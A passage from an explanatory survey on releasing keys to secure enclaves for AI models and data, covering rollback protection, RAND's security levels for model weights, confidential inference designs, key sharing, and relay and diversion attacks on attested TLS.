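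Gregor and colleagues also report on a company that uses Palaemon in production to convert handwritten documents to text. Processing an image took 1,202 milliseconds on average, up from 323. That slowdown reflects the company's whole setup, including encrypted code, models and images, so it is a poor measure of how much time the approvals add.

### Showing that a stored list is the newest

Both Palaemon and the Cloud Key Store have to survive restarts. An enclave's protection lasts only while its program runs (Keshavarzi and Chockler, 2025, *TEE Is Not a Healer*), so access rules saved on the operator's disk are open to rollback. Cloud software restarts often, giving an attacker many opportunities for rollback (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024, *CRISP*).

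The two systems use nearly the same defence. Palaemon stores a version number $v$ in its encrypted database and compares it with a hardware counter $c$ that can only go up:

- At startup, Palaemon exits unless $v = c$. It then raises $c$ by one before it accepts any request.
- At a normal shutdown, it finishes its work and raises $v$ by one, so that the two match again.

An older copy of the database has a lower $v$, so Palaemon refuses to start with it. A second copy of Palaemon started alongside the first also finds a mismatch and exits. Otherwise, an operator with two copies could send a removal to one and key requests to the other.

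The counter changes only once per run, which avoids the problems of frequent updates. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that one increment of an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory behind the counters wore out after 1.05 million writes. At one update every 250 milliseconds, the memory would wear out in about three days. Gregor and colleagues got 13 increments per second from the hardware. A program could count about 100,000 times faster using an ordinary file protected by Palaemon.

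In exchange, Palaemon treats every crash as an attack. After a power cut, $v$ is still one behind $c$, so even the newest database fails the check. Kurnikov and colleagues accept this too, because their enclave cannot detect how many changes it has lost. In *Rollbaccine*, Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) call this rollback detection, which turns an attack into a denial of service. The stronger property, rollback resistance, also requires the program to recover enough data to continue. Detection would protect the hospital's secrets, but if the key service did not start, no patient would get predictions. Gregor and colleagues assume well-maintained machines with backup power, and expect to switch to another Palaemon instance after an unplanned outage.

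Matetic and colleagues avoid the hardware counter by spreading it over several machines. In ROTE, an enclave that changes its state sends a new counter value to enclaves on other machines, which remember it. After a restart, it asks them for the value and compares it with the one in its stored file. The group needs

$$n = f + 2u + 1$$

machines, where $f$ is the number that an attacker may have compromised and $u$ the number that may be unreachable. The formula follows from counting. An update reaches at least $n - u$ machines, and so does a later read. These two sets overlap in at least $n - 2u = f + 1$ machines, so at least one honest machine has seen the update and also answers the read. With one compromised and one unreachable machine, the group needs four.

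Matetic and colleagues measured update times of one to two milliseconds on a local network. An attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. Gregor and colleagues consider the scheme less robust than a hardware counter, but Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling SGX's platform software, or removing the battery that powers a computer's startup settings, deletes hardware counters too. Which is safer probably depends on who owns the machines. If one cloud company runs the whole group, it can restart all of them, so the hospital would want some of the machines hosted elsewhere.

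ROTE cannot replace a machine that fails permanently, an ability that *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls critical for production systems. Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023) added this ability in *Nimble*, and they list access control changes among the data that need protection from rollback.

Nimble keeps an append-only ledger for each application. The application can store its data anywhere and puts a hash of each new version in the ledger. Several small enclaves, called endorsers, store only the latest entry in each ledger. To read, the application sends a nonce and accepts the answer only if a majority of endorsers have signed both the nonce and the latest entry. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, so at least one signer has recorded the last update. The endorsers' code has no function for returning to an earlier entry. Unlike ROTE, Nimble assumes that no endorser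 is compromised, and setting $f = 0$ in ROTE's formula gives the same majority rule.

To replace its endorsers, Nimble first has a majority of the old ones sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new endorsers start only after checking those signatures and confirming that their own state includes every entry. Angel and colleagues proved the safety of the core protocol with Dafny, a program verifier. Nimble's trusted code is about 2,300 lines, compared with 1,100 for ROTE.

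Adding an entry took a median of 30 to 40 milliseconds when Nimble stored its ledgers in Azure's replicated storage, though some requests took up to two seconds. With an in-memory store, the median was under 2.5 milliseconds. Replacing all the endorsers stopped the service for 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and for 7.1 seconds with a million. A hospital that changes its list a few times a day would not notice these delays. If a majority of the endorsers fail at once, Nimble must either stop or give up its guarantee.

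Sometimes the owner has a good reason to restore an older list. If an administrator deleted 1,000 entries by mistake, the hospital would want yesterday's list back, but a system that accepts only newer versions would reject it as an attack. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present Rebound, a framework that blocks unauthorised rollbacks but lets authorised parties restore a chosen earlier state and leaves an auditable record. The hospital would still have to check the old list for entries it had since removed on purpose, such as a patient or a flawed program.

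## 2024 to 2025: AI developers plan the gate for their own model weights

If someone stole the hospital's disease model, the hospital would lose its work and its patients might lose some privacy. The companies that train the largest AI models also worry about harm to the public, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out what it would take to prevent such a theft.

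Training a model costs far more than running it, which makes the weights an attractive target. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights might reveal it.

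### What RAND asks at its two highest levels

RAND defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably withstand. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable nations give top priority.

From SL4 upward, RAND recommends running models in enclaves, under three conditions:

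- The enclave resists physical attacks.
- The enclave generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key exists nowhere else.
- The enclave runs only signed code that people have specified and audited in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model, and outputs nothing but the model's response.

RAND's condition on the key is stricter than any in the earlier designs. AWS KMS and SeSeMI's KeyService both hold a key outside the prediction enclave and send it in after checking the evidence. Taken literally, RAND's condition means that no outside service has a model key to release.

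The experts overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. Enclaves on GPUs, the chips that run most large models, offered no protection against physical attacks.

RAND also advises developers not to rely on enclaves alone. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. One measure is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so a complete copy would take 20 years to leave. Some of the experts thought such limits ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

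For SL5, RAND proposed a device modelled on the hardware security module. It would store the weights themselves instead of only a key. It would run the model and do limited fine-tuning (further training), but would have no function for outputting the weights. Hardware would enforce these limits, so a stolen code-signing key would not be enough to remove them. RAND knew of no such device and suggested a completely isolated network as the alternative.

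SL5 also rules out any way of recovering a lost key, and RAND accepts that the data would be lost with it. AWS Support, by contrast, can restore a customer's access to a locked key. RAND concluded that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024.

### The levels in 2026

RAND's security levels are still the common reference. RAND (2026) extended the framework beyond weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposed a national programme to reach the top level.

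The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as new chips and buildings. It calls for every AI chip that handles the weights to have an identity key built in during manufacture, keep its keys out of the host computer's reach, attest its state to remote parties, and run only signed code. Operations on the keys that protect the weights should need two authorised people.

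Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on an enclave in the computer's main processor, and that chip makers still exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

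### The release sequence for a large model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, turns RAND's short recommendations into a design. Dan Lahav, who leads Pattern Labs, co-authored those recommendations, so the paper is better read as an elaboration of RAND's advice than as an independent test of it.

Like the hospital's case, it involves a model owner, a user and a company that runs the machines, none of whom wants to trust the others. The owner first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The enclave's image contains only a general-purpose loader, with no weights or secrets, because anyone who gets the image can inspect its contents. A program outside the enclave starts it, passes it the encrypted weights, and carries its messages to the key service but cannot read them.

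The release then works much as it does in AWS KMS. The key service checks the enclave's evidence and returns the data key, encrypted with the public key in that evidence. The size of the weights adds a complication because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an owner could exceed the limit by encrypting many models, or the same model many times, with one key. AES-GCM also limits a single message to about 64 GiB, so an owner would have to divide a 2-terabyte model into at least 30 pieces.

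### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where the owner could put the key service:

| Place | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Convenient, and often checks attestation evidence already | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, could get the weights decrypted |
| A machine that the owner controls | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the release rule | The owner has to build a secure key service, check evidence correctly, and protect a connection over an outside network |
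| Inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves the enclave, and there is no outside connection to attack | The owner still has to build the service, and the enclave may have nowhere to store the key |

The cloud provider's service is the easiest to use, but anyone who can edit its policy can remove the gate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker might control the provider or the owner's cloud account, so the service would not be secure under their assumptions.

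Running the service elsewhere solves this problem, but the owner has to write the code that verifies evidence. If that code accepted an invalid signature, a malicious program could pass as the approved one. A large AI developer can probably employ people to write the code correctly. For a hospital, an established cloud service might be safer in practice, even though its policy can be edited.

Only the service inside the enclave fits RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5, but some enclaves that isolate a whole virtual machine have no lasting storage and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the enclave on permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory, though they say this complicates the engineering.

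That arrangement could also make a model easy to lose. Training usually leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights, which a thief could steal more easily than the encrypted one, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying it after encryption. The alternative is to train inside an enclave from the start. But if the unencrypted copy were gone and the only key were in one enclave's memory, a power cut would destroy a model that may have cost over $100 million. The owner would need several enclaves to hold the key, and a way for them to share it without weakening the gate.

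### Logging, and a key service that stays offline

Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to log each use of the key to decrypt weights. The log should be easy to review, since a developer knows when it starts new servers and can investigate any key release that doesn't match one. For SL4, RAND adds that hardware should prevent anyone from editing the logs, for example by sending them over a one-way connection to a separate network. However, a log only helps after a key release, and the developer cannot take back stolen weights.

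For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key service only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an attacker less time to try a request. Running enclaves don't need the service because they already have the model in memory. The method suits a model that runs on a few machines for a small group of users. A public chatbot that starts servers all day as demand changes would need the key service online most of the time.

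Pattern Labs and Anthropic also remind owners to withdraw a program's approval when they retire it, particularly if the reason is a security flaw.

### What makes a measurement worth trusting

All three placements depend on the measurement that the owner approved. A measurement identifies a compiled file, which people can't easily read, so approving it makes sense only if the source code is safe and the file was built from that code.

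Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code. If the owner and the cloud provider share the code, each can check that it doesn't leak what they care about. If the code is open source, users can check it too. In the hospital's case, Ana or an expert she trusts could look for a line that saves her record.

Inspection does not catch changes made during compilation. If an attacker controls the machine that builds the enclave, they can add code that copies the weights, and the owner will put the altered program's measurement on the access list. Even if the machine is not compromised, the other parties have to trust whoever did the build.

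A reproducible build removes most of that trust. Everyone who builds the same source $S$ gets exactly the same file, so an auditor can compare

$$H(\mathrm{build}_{\text{owner}}(S)) = H(\mathrm{build}_{\text{auditor}}(S))$$

where $H$ is the hash that produces the measurement. The auditor can then discard their own copy. Every stage has to be reproducible, which usually means compiling the program, assembling it with its libraries into a container image, and packaging that image as an enclave. If one tool writes the current time into its output, the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with anything.

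Where reproducible builds aren't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or relying on a third party to build and vouch for the program. Both seem weaker than reproducible builds, because analysis can miss a small change and a third party is one more organisation to trust.

The enclave should also contain little outside software, since a flaw in any of it can expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only what the loader needs. They advise the same care with build tools, citing a 2016 security talk that showed developers were downloading enclave tools over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the network could have replaced them.

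This advice is hard to apply to AI software. RAND expects that popular machine-learning frameworks would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages, and that securing or replacing one would take very significant effort. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping the framework outside the enclave.

### Two ways to bring the accelerator inside

Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are separate from the main processor. Releasing the model key to an enclave on the main processor isn't enough if the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the accelerator.

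An accelerator with native support has its own isolation, encryption and attestation, so it can receive the key directly. The weights then stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, and the main processor only forwards data it can't read. Alternatively, an enclave on the main processor receives the key, decrypts the weights, and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The owner then has to trust more software, and the key service needs evidence about both chips. Release rules began to combine this evidence in 2026.

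The other way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's enclave. The processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can use the accelerator, but data cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this "is not airtight". A simpler version treats the entire virtual machine as the enclave, with the accelerator inside it, which adds the operating system to the trusted code.

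Thiergart and colleagues go further than either. They want the accelerator to control its own isolation whatever the host computer does, and they point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted hardware. They also require encryption on the links between accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave that encryption out of scope, which matters because a large model is usually spread over many chips that constantly pass data to each other.

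### Anthropic's small loader

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published alongside the joint paper, outlines Anthropic's own research. Because not all accelerators fully support enclaves, Anthropic was exploring a small trusted loader that runs in a virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the server.

The loader decrypts the weights and requests, sends them to the accelerator, and returns encrypted results. The rest of the server interacts with it as if it were an accelerator. Most of the serving software runs outside the loader, so it can change often without affecting the loader's measurement. A separate server that turns prompts into tokens also has to read users' text. Anthropic considers that server's security equally important but doesn't describe it.

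Software outside the loader sends it programs to run on the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is meant to sign only code that several engineers have reviewed. A TPM measures the loader as it starts, and a key server checks the measurement before releasing keys.

The design keeps frequently changing code out of the measurement, so the gate also depends on the signing key. The evidence identifies the loader, but the signature is the only check on what the loader runs. An intruder who controlled the build server could approve a harmful program without changing the measurement. Approving enclaves by signer has the same weakness, though here the requirement for several reviewers makes it harder for one employee to exploit.

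Anthropic writes that if the loader runs correctly, the system stays confidential whatever the untrusted part does. Reviewing each program separately is not enough to ensure this. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host might combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. They say current systems lack a defence against this and suggest two. The chip's firmware could allow only approved sequences, or developers could merge the operations into larger units and verify those.

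Anthropic's sketch also does not meet RAND's other conditions. It relies on the cloud companies for physical security and a trustworthy hypervisor, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators was not well established. Its keys come from a key server instead of being created in the enclave.

Anthropic writes that the decision whether to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver". The TPM can report that an unexpected program is running, but this protects the weights only if the key server then refuses to release the key. If Anthropic alone runs the server, a user who distrusts Anthropic gains little. The company says it is also exploring having other parties validate the code and run independent key servers.

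It mentions further checks the loader could include, such as limiting outgoing data or requiring a safety classifier's approval before the model runs. Anthropic calls all this early work and says it is too soon to predict what products might follow.

### What has reached customers

The products announced since then mainly protect customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that the Canadian developer Cohere had added enclaves to a service it already sold, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could read customers' data. In line with the advice on open source, Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export anything.

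*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sold it. Miller also describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. This is a very small sample, and the disconnections don't show where any secret leaked, but a provider's use of enclaves clearly doesn't settle whether its service is private.

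Also in November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a method for proving mathematically which model produced a response. This would expose a provider that substituted a cheaper model. The guarantee differs from that of key release because a correct proof does not stop the provider from copying the prompt.

It is harder to find out whether any developer has built the gate for its own weights. RAND advises developers at SL4 to keep the details of their weight security secret, so a developer's silence is weak evidence of whether it has built one.

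### When the user's device checks the server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a user doesn't need a key service to send data to an enclave. The user's software can check the enclave's evidence and encrypt the data with the public key in that evidence. Apple took this approach with Private Cloud Compute, a large service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

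As Apple describes it, a request works like this:

1. Apple records the measurement of each release of its server software in a public, append-only log, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. The device obtains evidence and public keys for a group of servers that could handle the request.
3. It accepts only servers whose measurements are in the log.
4. It encrypts the request with a new key, and encrypts that key separately for each accepted server.
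5. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The device therefore does the key service's job for its own request key. Offering several servers at once also avoids the problem of the user not knowing which machine will answer, which SeSeMI and S-FaaS solved with a central service. No service stores users' request keys where an attacker could steal them, and users have no access list to maintain.

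The public log replaces the access list, but Apple writes the entries. Apple could approve a release that saves requests, and devices would accept it. It would have to do so publicly, though, and a researcher might notice. This deters Apple only if people examine the releases. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple makes the devices, the server chips and the software.

Apple's design protects requests but doesn't address how a developer could hide weights from a cloud company, because Apple both supplies the model and runs the servers.

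### When several holders each release a share

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking that an operator ran a model honestly. It keeps a key service but splits it up, whereas Private Cloud Compute avoids a central key service. The operator puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, other machines decrypt the record, run the model again in enclaves and compare the results. A dishonest operator loses some of the deposit.

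No single party has the decryption key. The system divides it into $n$ shares, any $t$ of which are enough to rebuild it. Alves and colleagues mention Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret $s$ in a polynomial with random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

Holder $i$ gets the value $f(i)$. With $t = 2$ the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 3, three holders get 8, 11 and 14. The holders of 8 and 11 can extend the line back to zero and find $2 \times 8 - 11 = 5$, while one holder alone can't tell which of the many lines through a single point is the right one. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

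To rebuild the key, an enclave sends its attestation evidence to the holders. Each holder independently checks that the enclave is genuine, that it runs approved software and that the evidence is recent. The holder then opens an attested TLS connection and sends its share. With enough shares, the enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record, reruns the model and erases the key.

An attacker therefore has to corrupt $t$ holders, and the system keeps working as long as no more than $n - t$ are unavailable. If three of five shares are required, the system tolerates two corrupt holders or two absent ones. Containment Chamber spreads its shares over three AWS accounts, while EigenAI's holders belong to a network of separate verifiers, so its scheme doesn't depend on any single company being honest.

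Splitting the key doesn't help if all the holders have approved a flawed program or if someone can forge the chip maker's evidence, because each holder will then release its share. The enclave also rebuilds the whole key, which covers every record from the same period, not only the disputed one. Alves and colleagues limit the damage by replacing the key regularly and having the holders refuse to rebuild retired keys.

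It is also unclear how well EigenAI hides requests from the operator. Alves and colleagues say the operator never sees readable data, but in their algorithm the operator runs the model on the request and encrypts the request only afterwards. Unless the operator also uses an enclave, it must be able to read the request. The split key protects the published record, and Alves and colleagues do not use it for model weights.

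## 2025 to 2026: is the machine that was checked the one that receives the key?

EigenAI's key holders send their shares over attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with attestation evidence about the program at the other end. SeSeMI's KeyService does much the same with RA-TLS. The sender checks the evidence and then trusts the connection, which is safe only if the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

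A measurement can't establish that the machine that was checked is the one that receives the key, because it identifies a program, and every server running the hospital's approved prediction program has the same measurement. In a relay attack, an intruder's machine presents a genuine enclave's evidence as its own. If nothing ties that evidence to the connection, the key service sends the model key to the intruder, because the signature is valid and the measurement is on the access list. In a diversion attack, the connection ends in a genuine enclave running the approved program, but on a different server from the one the hospital meant to reach.

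AWS KMS is less exposed to relays, because only the enclave's private key can open its reply.

### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys. In TLS 1.3, the current version, it goes roughly like this:

1. The client picks a secret number $x$ and sends $g^x$. The server picks $y$ and sends $g^y$. Both can now compute $g^{xy}$, but an eavesdropper who has seen only the two messages can't.
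2. Both ends derive a handshake key from $g^{xy}$ and those opening messages. The server uses it to encrypt its certificate and a signature made with the certificate's private key.
3. Both ends derive an application key from $g^{xy}$ and the conversation so far. This key encrypts everything the client sends afterwards, including any model key.

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) sorts attested TLS designs by when the processor signs the evidence. In RA-TLS, the processor signs before the handshake, so the evidence may already be old when the client sees it.

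Other designs have the processor sign the evidence during the handshake, so it is as fresh as the connection. The evidence still doesn't cover what happens later, and producing it slows the handshake. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose product Contrast works this way, measured a median of 1,020 milliseconds to set up a connection and produce evidence on Intel's TDX, and 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds. An ordinary connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds, so Rudy sees little point in designing to save a round trip. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-chair of the IETF group working on the problem, objects that the benefit of saving one depends on the distance between the two ends.

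The remaining option is to finish an ordinary handshake and then send the evidence over the connection. The enclave can send new evidence later without reconnecting, which suits long-lived connections like the one SeSeMI's prediction enclave keeps open to KeyService. The party sending secrets has to wait until the check succeeds. Google, Microsoft and the enclave software SCONE already use this approach.

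### What the formal analyses proved

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led most of the work on whether these designs provide the security they are meant to. The main tool is ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for ways an attacker who controls the network could defeat a stated goal. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so the faults it finds are in how the protocol uses that cryptography.

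Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, set three goals for the attestation part: nobody can alter the evidence, it belongs to the server's connection key, and it is fresh. They analysed RA-TLS and an IETF draft that puts evidence inside the handshake. Both designs send evidence in place of the server's usual certificate, so the client learns what the server runs but loses the proof of whose server it is, which TLS already provided. This gap allows diversion attacks, in which the hospital could connect to a different server, possibly one in an attacker's own building.

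The second analysis concerned relays. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a version of the handshake design with the diversion problem already fixed, so any remaining attack would be a separate one. Their goal is a correlation. For any evidence $e$ and keys $k_1$ and $k_2$,

$$\text{client accepts } e \text{ with } k_1 \ \wedge\ \text{enclave issues } e \text{ with } k_2 \ \Rightarrow\ k_1 = k_2$$

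The client and the enclave that produced the evidence must share the same key $k$. This goal has three levels, depending on whether $k$ is the shared secret $g^{xy}$ (level 1), the handshake key (level 2) or the application key (level 3). Each level implies the ones below it. Only level 3 covers the key that encrypts the client's secret. When the two ends derive the handshake key, the server has not yet authenticated itself, so the client could be sharing that key with anyone.

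Designs that use the handshake differ in the value that the enclave includes in its signed evidence. Sardar and colleagues tested seven:

| Value in the evidence | Where it appears | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design | None |
| 2. Client's separate attestation nonce | No system named | None |
| 3. Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No system named | Level 1 |
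| 4. Server's public key | No system named | None |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | No system named | Level 1 |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | The IETF draft | Level 1 |

All seven values are open to relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues propose an eighth that reaches level 2. They conclude that level 3 "may not be possible" inside the handshake without further assumptions, but they do not prove it impossible.

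The attacks don't all need the same conditions. Where the evidence includes only a nonce, an intruder can pass the client's nonce on to a genuine enclave. Evidence that includes the server's public key is harder to misuse, because the intruder also needs the matching private key. The intruder might get that key if an operator installs it while the program is running, or if a bug leaks it. The title of the published vulnerability record refers to extracted TLS keys. The result for Contrast and Cocos AI therefore depends on whether an intruder obtains the connection key. If so, the evidence no longer protects new clients, even though the enclave is still running the right program.

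The risk this poses to a key service depends on how often such keys leak. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that a key can also be guessable from the start. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly random numbers while reporting success, and software may use such numbers to create TLS keys. The paper doesn't show that this flaw affected any attested TLS product, but the flaw makes it seem less safe to assume that a key is perfectly secret.

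The proofs cover connections in which the server provides the evidence. That matches the step where the hospital sends its model key to SeSeMI's KeyService, but not the later step where a prediction enclave connects to KeyService as a client and has to prove itself. The proofs also leave out handshakes that reuse a key from an earlier session. Participants in the IETF have reproduced the results, some with their own formal models, and the researchers haven't published attack code.

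### CVE-2026-33697 and the systems named

The researchers first reported the flaw on 7 October 2025, to the maker of Cocos AI, a platform that lets several parties compute on private data in confidential virtual machines. The vendor acknowledged the report in December, and in March 2026 the flaw entered the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the vendor's own product among those affected.

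More acknowledgements followed in the summer. In July the developers archived the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast. In September Privasys, which had added attestation to its versions of two TLS libraries, moved the evidence from inside the handshake to after it.

In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar (2026) also lists Meta's AI service, whose design at the time used the client's TLS nonce. By September Meta had updated its specification to use an attestation nonce and the server's public key, but Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable, along with Contrast. Sardar points out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system at length without finding the relay attacks. Reviewers who read code line by line can easily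 miss a fault in the order and content of messages.

By mid-September, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published vulnerability records against attestation evidence in the handshake, with severity scores up to 10. Many of these records overlap, since three describe the original Cocos AI flaw and five cover Privasys's versions of it. The highest score went to a fault in Contrast's generated policies, which didn't detect every substituted software image. That fault is serious for a gate that depends on measurements, but it has little to do with connections.

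### What the other side says

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, responds to headlines suggesting that the technology's core was broken. The company accepts the findings but attributes the flaw to one way of building the protocol, and considers the hardware and remote attestation sound. Anjuna has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction holds for these attacks. A hospital could keep its processors and access list and replace only the connection protocol. Until it did, a key sent over the wrong connection would be unprotected even if the hardware was sound.

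A second reply is more technical. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a successor to the withdrawn IETF draft. They keep the evidence inside the handshake, but the signed value now depends on both opening messages and on the server's public key:

$$b = F\big(H(\text{client's message} \,\|\, \text{server's message}),\ H(PK_{\text{server}})\big)$$

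Each end contributes fresh random material, so no two connections have the same $b$. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this resists relays just as well as any value taken from the finished handshake does.

Sardar and colleagues answer that the opening messages are public, so $b$ doesn't depend directly on any secret that only the two ends share. In their analysis, the draft fails at level 3. Sheffer and colleagues reply that $b$ doesn't need to be secret, because an eavesdropper lacks the private numbers used to create the opening messages and can't complete the handshake.

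Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about keys. Sheffer and colleagues require that the server's private key be created in the enclave and never leave it, and that the TLS software not leak session keys. If those conditions hold, an intruder can't pose as the enclave. Sardar and colleagues want protection to hold even if the server's private key leaks. Their standard seems better for a key service, since otherwise one leaked connection key can lead to the theft of a model. Sheffer and colleagues do recommend an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence, which addresses diversion, and they say their design still needs formal validation.

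### Evidence after the handshake, and the IETF's position

Sardar recommends moving the evidence to after the handshake. In the version that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the IETF in March, the client completes a normal TLS handshake and then sends a request over the connection. The server answers with its certificate, a signature and its evidence. An existing TLS feature, exported authenticators, ties the answer to that connection.

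Sardar and colleagues expect this proposal to reach level 3, but Sardar helped write it, and its formal analysis was still under way when the researchers announced the attacks on its rivals. The proposal also leaves work for the application. The IETF's *SEAT* minutes for November 2025 record Paul Wouters asking how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation check has succeeded. This is awkward for a chat program but less of a problem for a key service, which already has to make a decision before it sends a key.

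The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is meant to settle the matter. Under its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, it will write a standard for attested TLS 1.3, with formal analysis, that adds no new messages and doesn't change how keys are derived. The charter doesn't specify whether evidence is sent during or after the handshake. The IETF's June draft, *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), lists binding to the connection as an essential goal and delivering secrets as a use.

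The group had not adopted a protocol by the summer. In July, *SEAT Architecture*, by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, offered a common security argument as input to the design. Sheffer and colleagues posted their latest revision in August as an individual proposal. Anyone building a key service now therefore has to choose an approach without a standard, and should at least know which connection keys that approach relies on.

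### TLSLatch: evidence about one session

Instead of changing TLS, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, add a check around it. They begin with what an attacker would need in order to read a client's secret and still pass the request on to the real service, so that nobody notices. The attacker must satisfy the client's check of the service's identity. In addition, the attacker needs either an accepted enclave that gives up the client's data, or a copy of the secret that the evidence endorses. Designs differ in what that secret is and how long a stolen copy stays useful:

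| Design | Secret that the evidence endorses | How long a stolen copy is useful |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS | The enclave's TLS private key | Until the enclave renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server's key for opening requests | Until the server renews it |
| *Separate but Together* | The server's secret number $y$ | One connection |
| TLSLatch | The server's secret number $y$ | One connection |

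*Separate but Together*, the earlier work by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, requires changes to the TLS software. TLSLatch, the system Gu and colleagues built, leaves the software and certificates as they are:

1. The client and server begin an ordinary handshake. A small agent in the server's confidential virtual machine watches the server send $g^y$ and records which local connection it belongs to.
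2. The agent obtains evidence that includes a hash of $g^y$.
3. An agent on the client's machine lets the first handshake message out but holds back everything after it.
4. The client's agent compares the hash in the evidence with the $g^y$ that the client received. If they match and the evidence is acceptable, it releases the traffic. Otherwise it drops it.

Like the value that Sheffer and colleagues use, $g^y$ is public. The agent protects the client by endorsing only a $g^y$ that it observed its own machine produce. An intruder who has stolen the server's certificate key still doesn't know $y$, so can't read the connection.

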